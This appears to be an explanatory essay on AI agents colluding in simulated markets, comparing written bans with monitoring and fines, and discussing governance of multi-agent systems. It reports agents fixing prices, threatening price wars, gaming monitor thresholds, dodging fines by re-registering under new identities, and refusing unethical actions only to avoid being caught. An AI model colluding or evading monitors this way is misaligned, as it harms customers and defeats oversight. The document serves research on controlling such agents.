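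The trial compared three conditions. In the first, agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the market each round for signs of collusion and applied a published set of escalating penalties. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. It could restore its status by returning to competitive behaviour. Every round, the agents also received a notice with their status and advice on how to restore it.

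Each pair of agents ran on either two copies of one model or two different models, chosen from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had 90 runs.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban had almost no effect on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings of models. Compared with no rule, the reduction was about 1.3 times the typical spread between runs, which is a large effect.

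Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference through incentives. Let Δπ be the extra profit per round from collusion, S the expected loss once enforcement begins, and p the chance that the evidence triggers it. Collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356. If the only penalty were one fine at the lowest rate, S would be 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, and the chance of a fine would have to be at least 56 per cent. At the middle rate, a 26 per cent chance would be enough. A written ban carries no penalty, so S is zero.

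The agents did not always obey the rules. The program penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. The program seems to have corrected agents more than it deterred them. The notices also told agents how to recover, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the correction came from the fines and how much from the advice.

A more serious problem is that the program based its fines on largely the same measures the researchers used to score the result. An agent could have learned to stay below the thresholds and found another way to keep prices high. If both firms cut their output to 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, as in the divided market, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. Yet the run would score 0, because neither firm would specialise or dominate. The monitoring program might still detect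 this, because it also looks for firms whose outputs stay suspiciously similar.

The opposite error is possible too. The paper notes that agents in the original experiment often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did that, the price would be 57.5, below the competitive 63.3, and most units would be made at the lower cost. The run would still score 4. Fines that pushed these firms back to the competitive equilibrium would make customers pay more. We can therefore be fairly confident that the penalties changed who made what, but the scores don't show that customers gained.

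The researchers acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of real business. For example, each firm kept its name throughout, so the program could always fine the right one, whereas a real agent might escape a penalty by registering again under another name. Tomašev and co-workers, whose proposals the paper discusses, want agents to have unforgeable identities and permanent records of their actions. Reputation systems also need stable identities, but even with them, reputation worked poorly in Tewolde and colleagues' games.

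### Skills that also serve a cartel

Remedies for failed cooperation could also help agents collude. Andon Labs saw Opus 4.8 accept an offer to fix prices and then raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. The model also frequently threatened a price war against agents that broke such agreements. These agents understood an offer, kept a promise and backed it with a believable threat, much as grim trigger requires, and cooperation researchers try to develop all of these abilities.

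The dual-use argument against cooperation research is that the communication and commitment that help agents keep promises also help them form cartels and make threats. Dafoe and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 and answered that cooperative skill does good on the whole if it spreads widely. But that would do little for people who have no agent of their own, like the customers at the vending machines. A narrower reply is that researchers could favour agents that cooperate when outsiders gain and refuse when outsiders lose, and put less work into skills that are mainly useful for private deals and threats.

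Separating the skills looks difficult. Promoting openness, for instance, can be risky, because public price lists let Anthropic's agents match one another's prices without exchanging a message. Dispositions may be easier to separate. GPT-5.5 could compete in the Arena and still declined every cartel that Fable 5 offered, but it had joined cartels in earlier Arena runs, so its refusal was not a fixed trait.

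The reasons behind a refusal also matter, because an agent that refuses only because it might get caught gives outsiders little protection where nobody is watching. When Opus 4.8 refused unethical actions, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, reasoning in one case that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics and integrity.

Researchers could test the narrower reply with matched pairs of games. The players' payoffs would be the same in both, say the sellers' 5, 3, 1 and 0, but outsiders would lose 6 from mutual cooperation in one game and gain 6 from it in the other. An agent's score would be its cooperation rate in the helpful game minus its rate in the harmful one. An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time in both games would score zero, as would one that never cooperates. An agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time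 in the helpful game and 10 per cent in the harmful one would score 80 percentage points.

The next step would be to train one copy of a model on the players' payoffs alone and another on payoffs that include outsiders, then compare them in unfamiliar settings. The tests should include partners that try to cheat, since concern for outsiders would be a poor trade-off if it left agents as easy to defraud as Opus 4.8. They should also include principals who order the agent to consider only profit. If the agent's concern for outsiders disappears under such an order, the training will have made it better at colluding for any principal who wants it to.

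### Who can apply a remedy

Anthropic can retrain its own models but not its competitors', and a fine works only where somebody has the authority to collect it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this limit, sorting deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. The Gradient Institute produced the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

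| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation | An insurer's agents processing claims | The organisation, over the whole system |
| Several, under agreed rules | Companies' agents on a shared marketplace | Each organisation over its own agents, and all of them through the shared rules |
| Nobody in overall charge | Agents dealing with strangers on the open internet | Mostly those who provide public infrastructure, or many parties acting together |

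Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to work out which of these situations it is in before it deploys agents, and to choose controls that match. An organisation that governs every agent can impose controls by itself. When several organisations are involved, conflicting incentives cause new failures, and each organisation has to rely on shared agreements for whatever its own controls can't reach. They want organisations to recognise that limit and to consider not deploying. For governments, they identify who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations.

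The report draws on existing research and consultation with industry. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer chances to step in when agents go wrong. This finding is a reason to want controls, but it is not evidence that any particular control works. Reid and colleagues point to gaps in the research on failures and warn that some oversight methods depend on features of current models that may not last.

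Their scheme helps show how widely the trials' results apply. The rule that stopped personal assistants from ordering food before reading their messages works only if one party controls the software, so it fits the first row best. Even there, authority alone is not enough. OpenAI governed all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it had switched off its monitoring for those tests.

The fines in *Institutional AI* could also work on a marketplace with several organisations, if its operator had the power to collect them. The firms would first have to accept a monitor that reduces their profits. They would also have to decide how much market data to publish, since the data that lets everyone check the monitor's decisions would also help the firms enforce a cartel. Agents in all three conditions of the experiment could already see their rival's past output, so the trial could not measure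 how much publishing this data would help a cartel.
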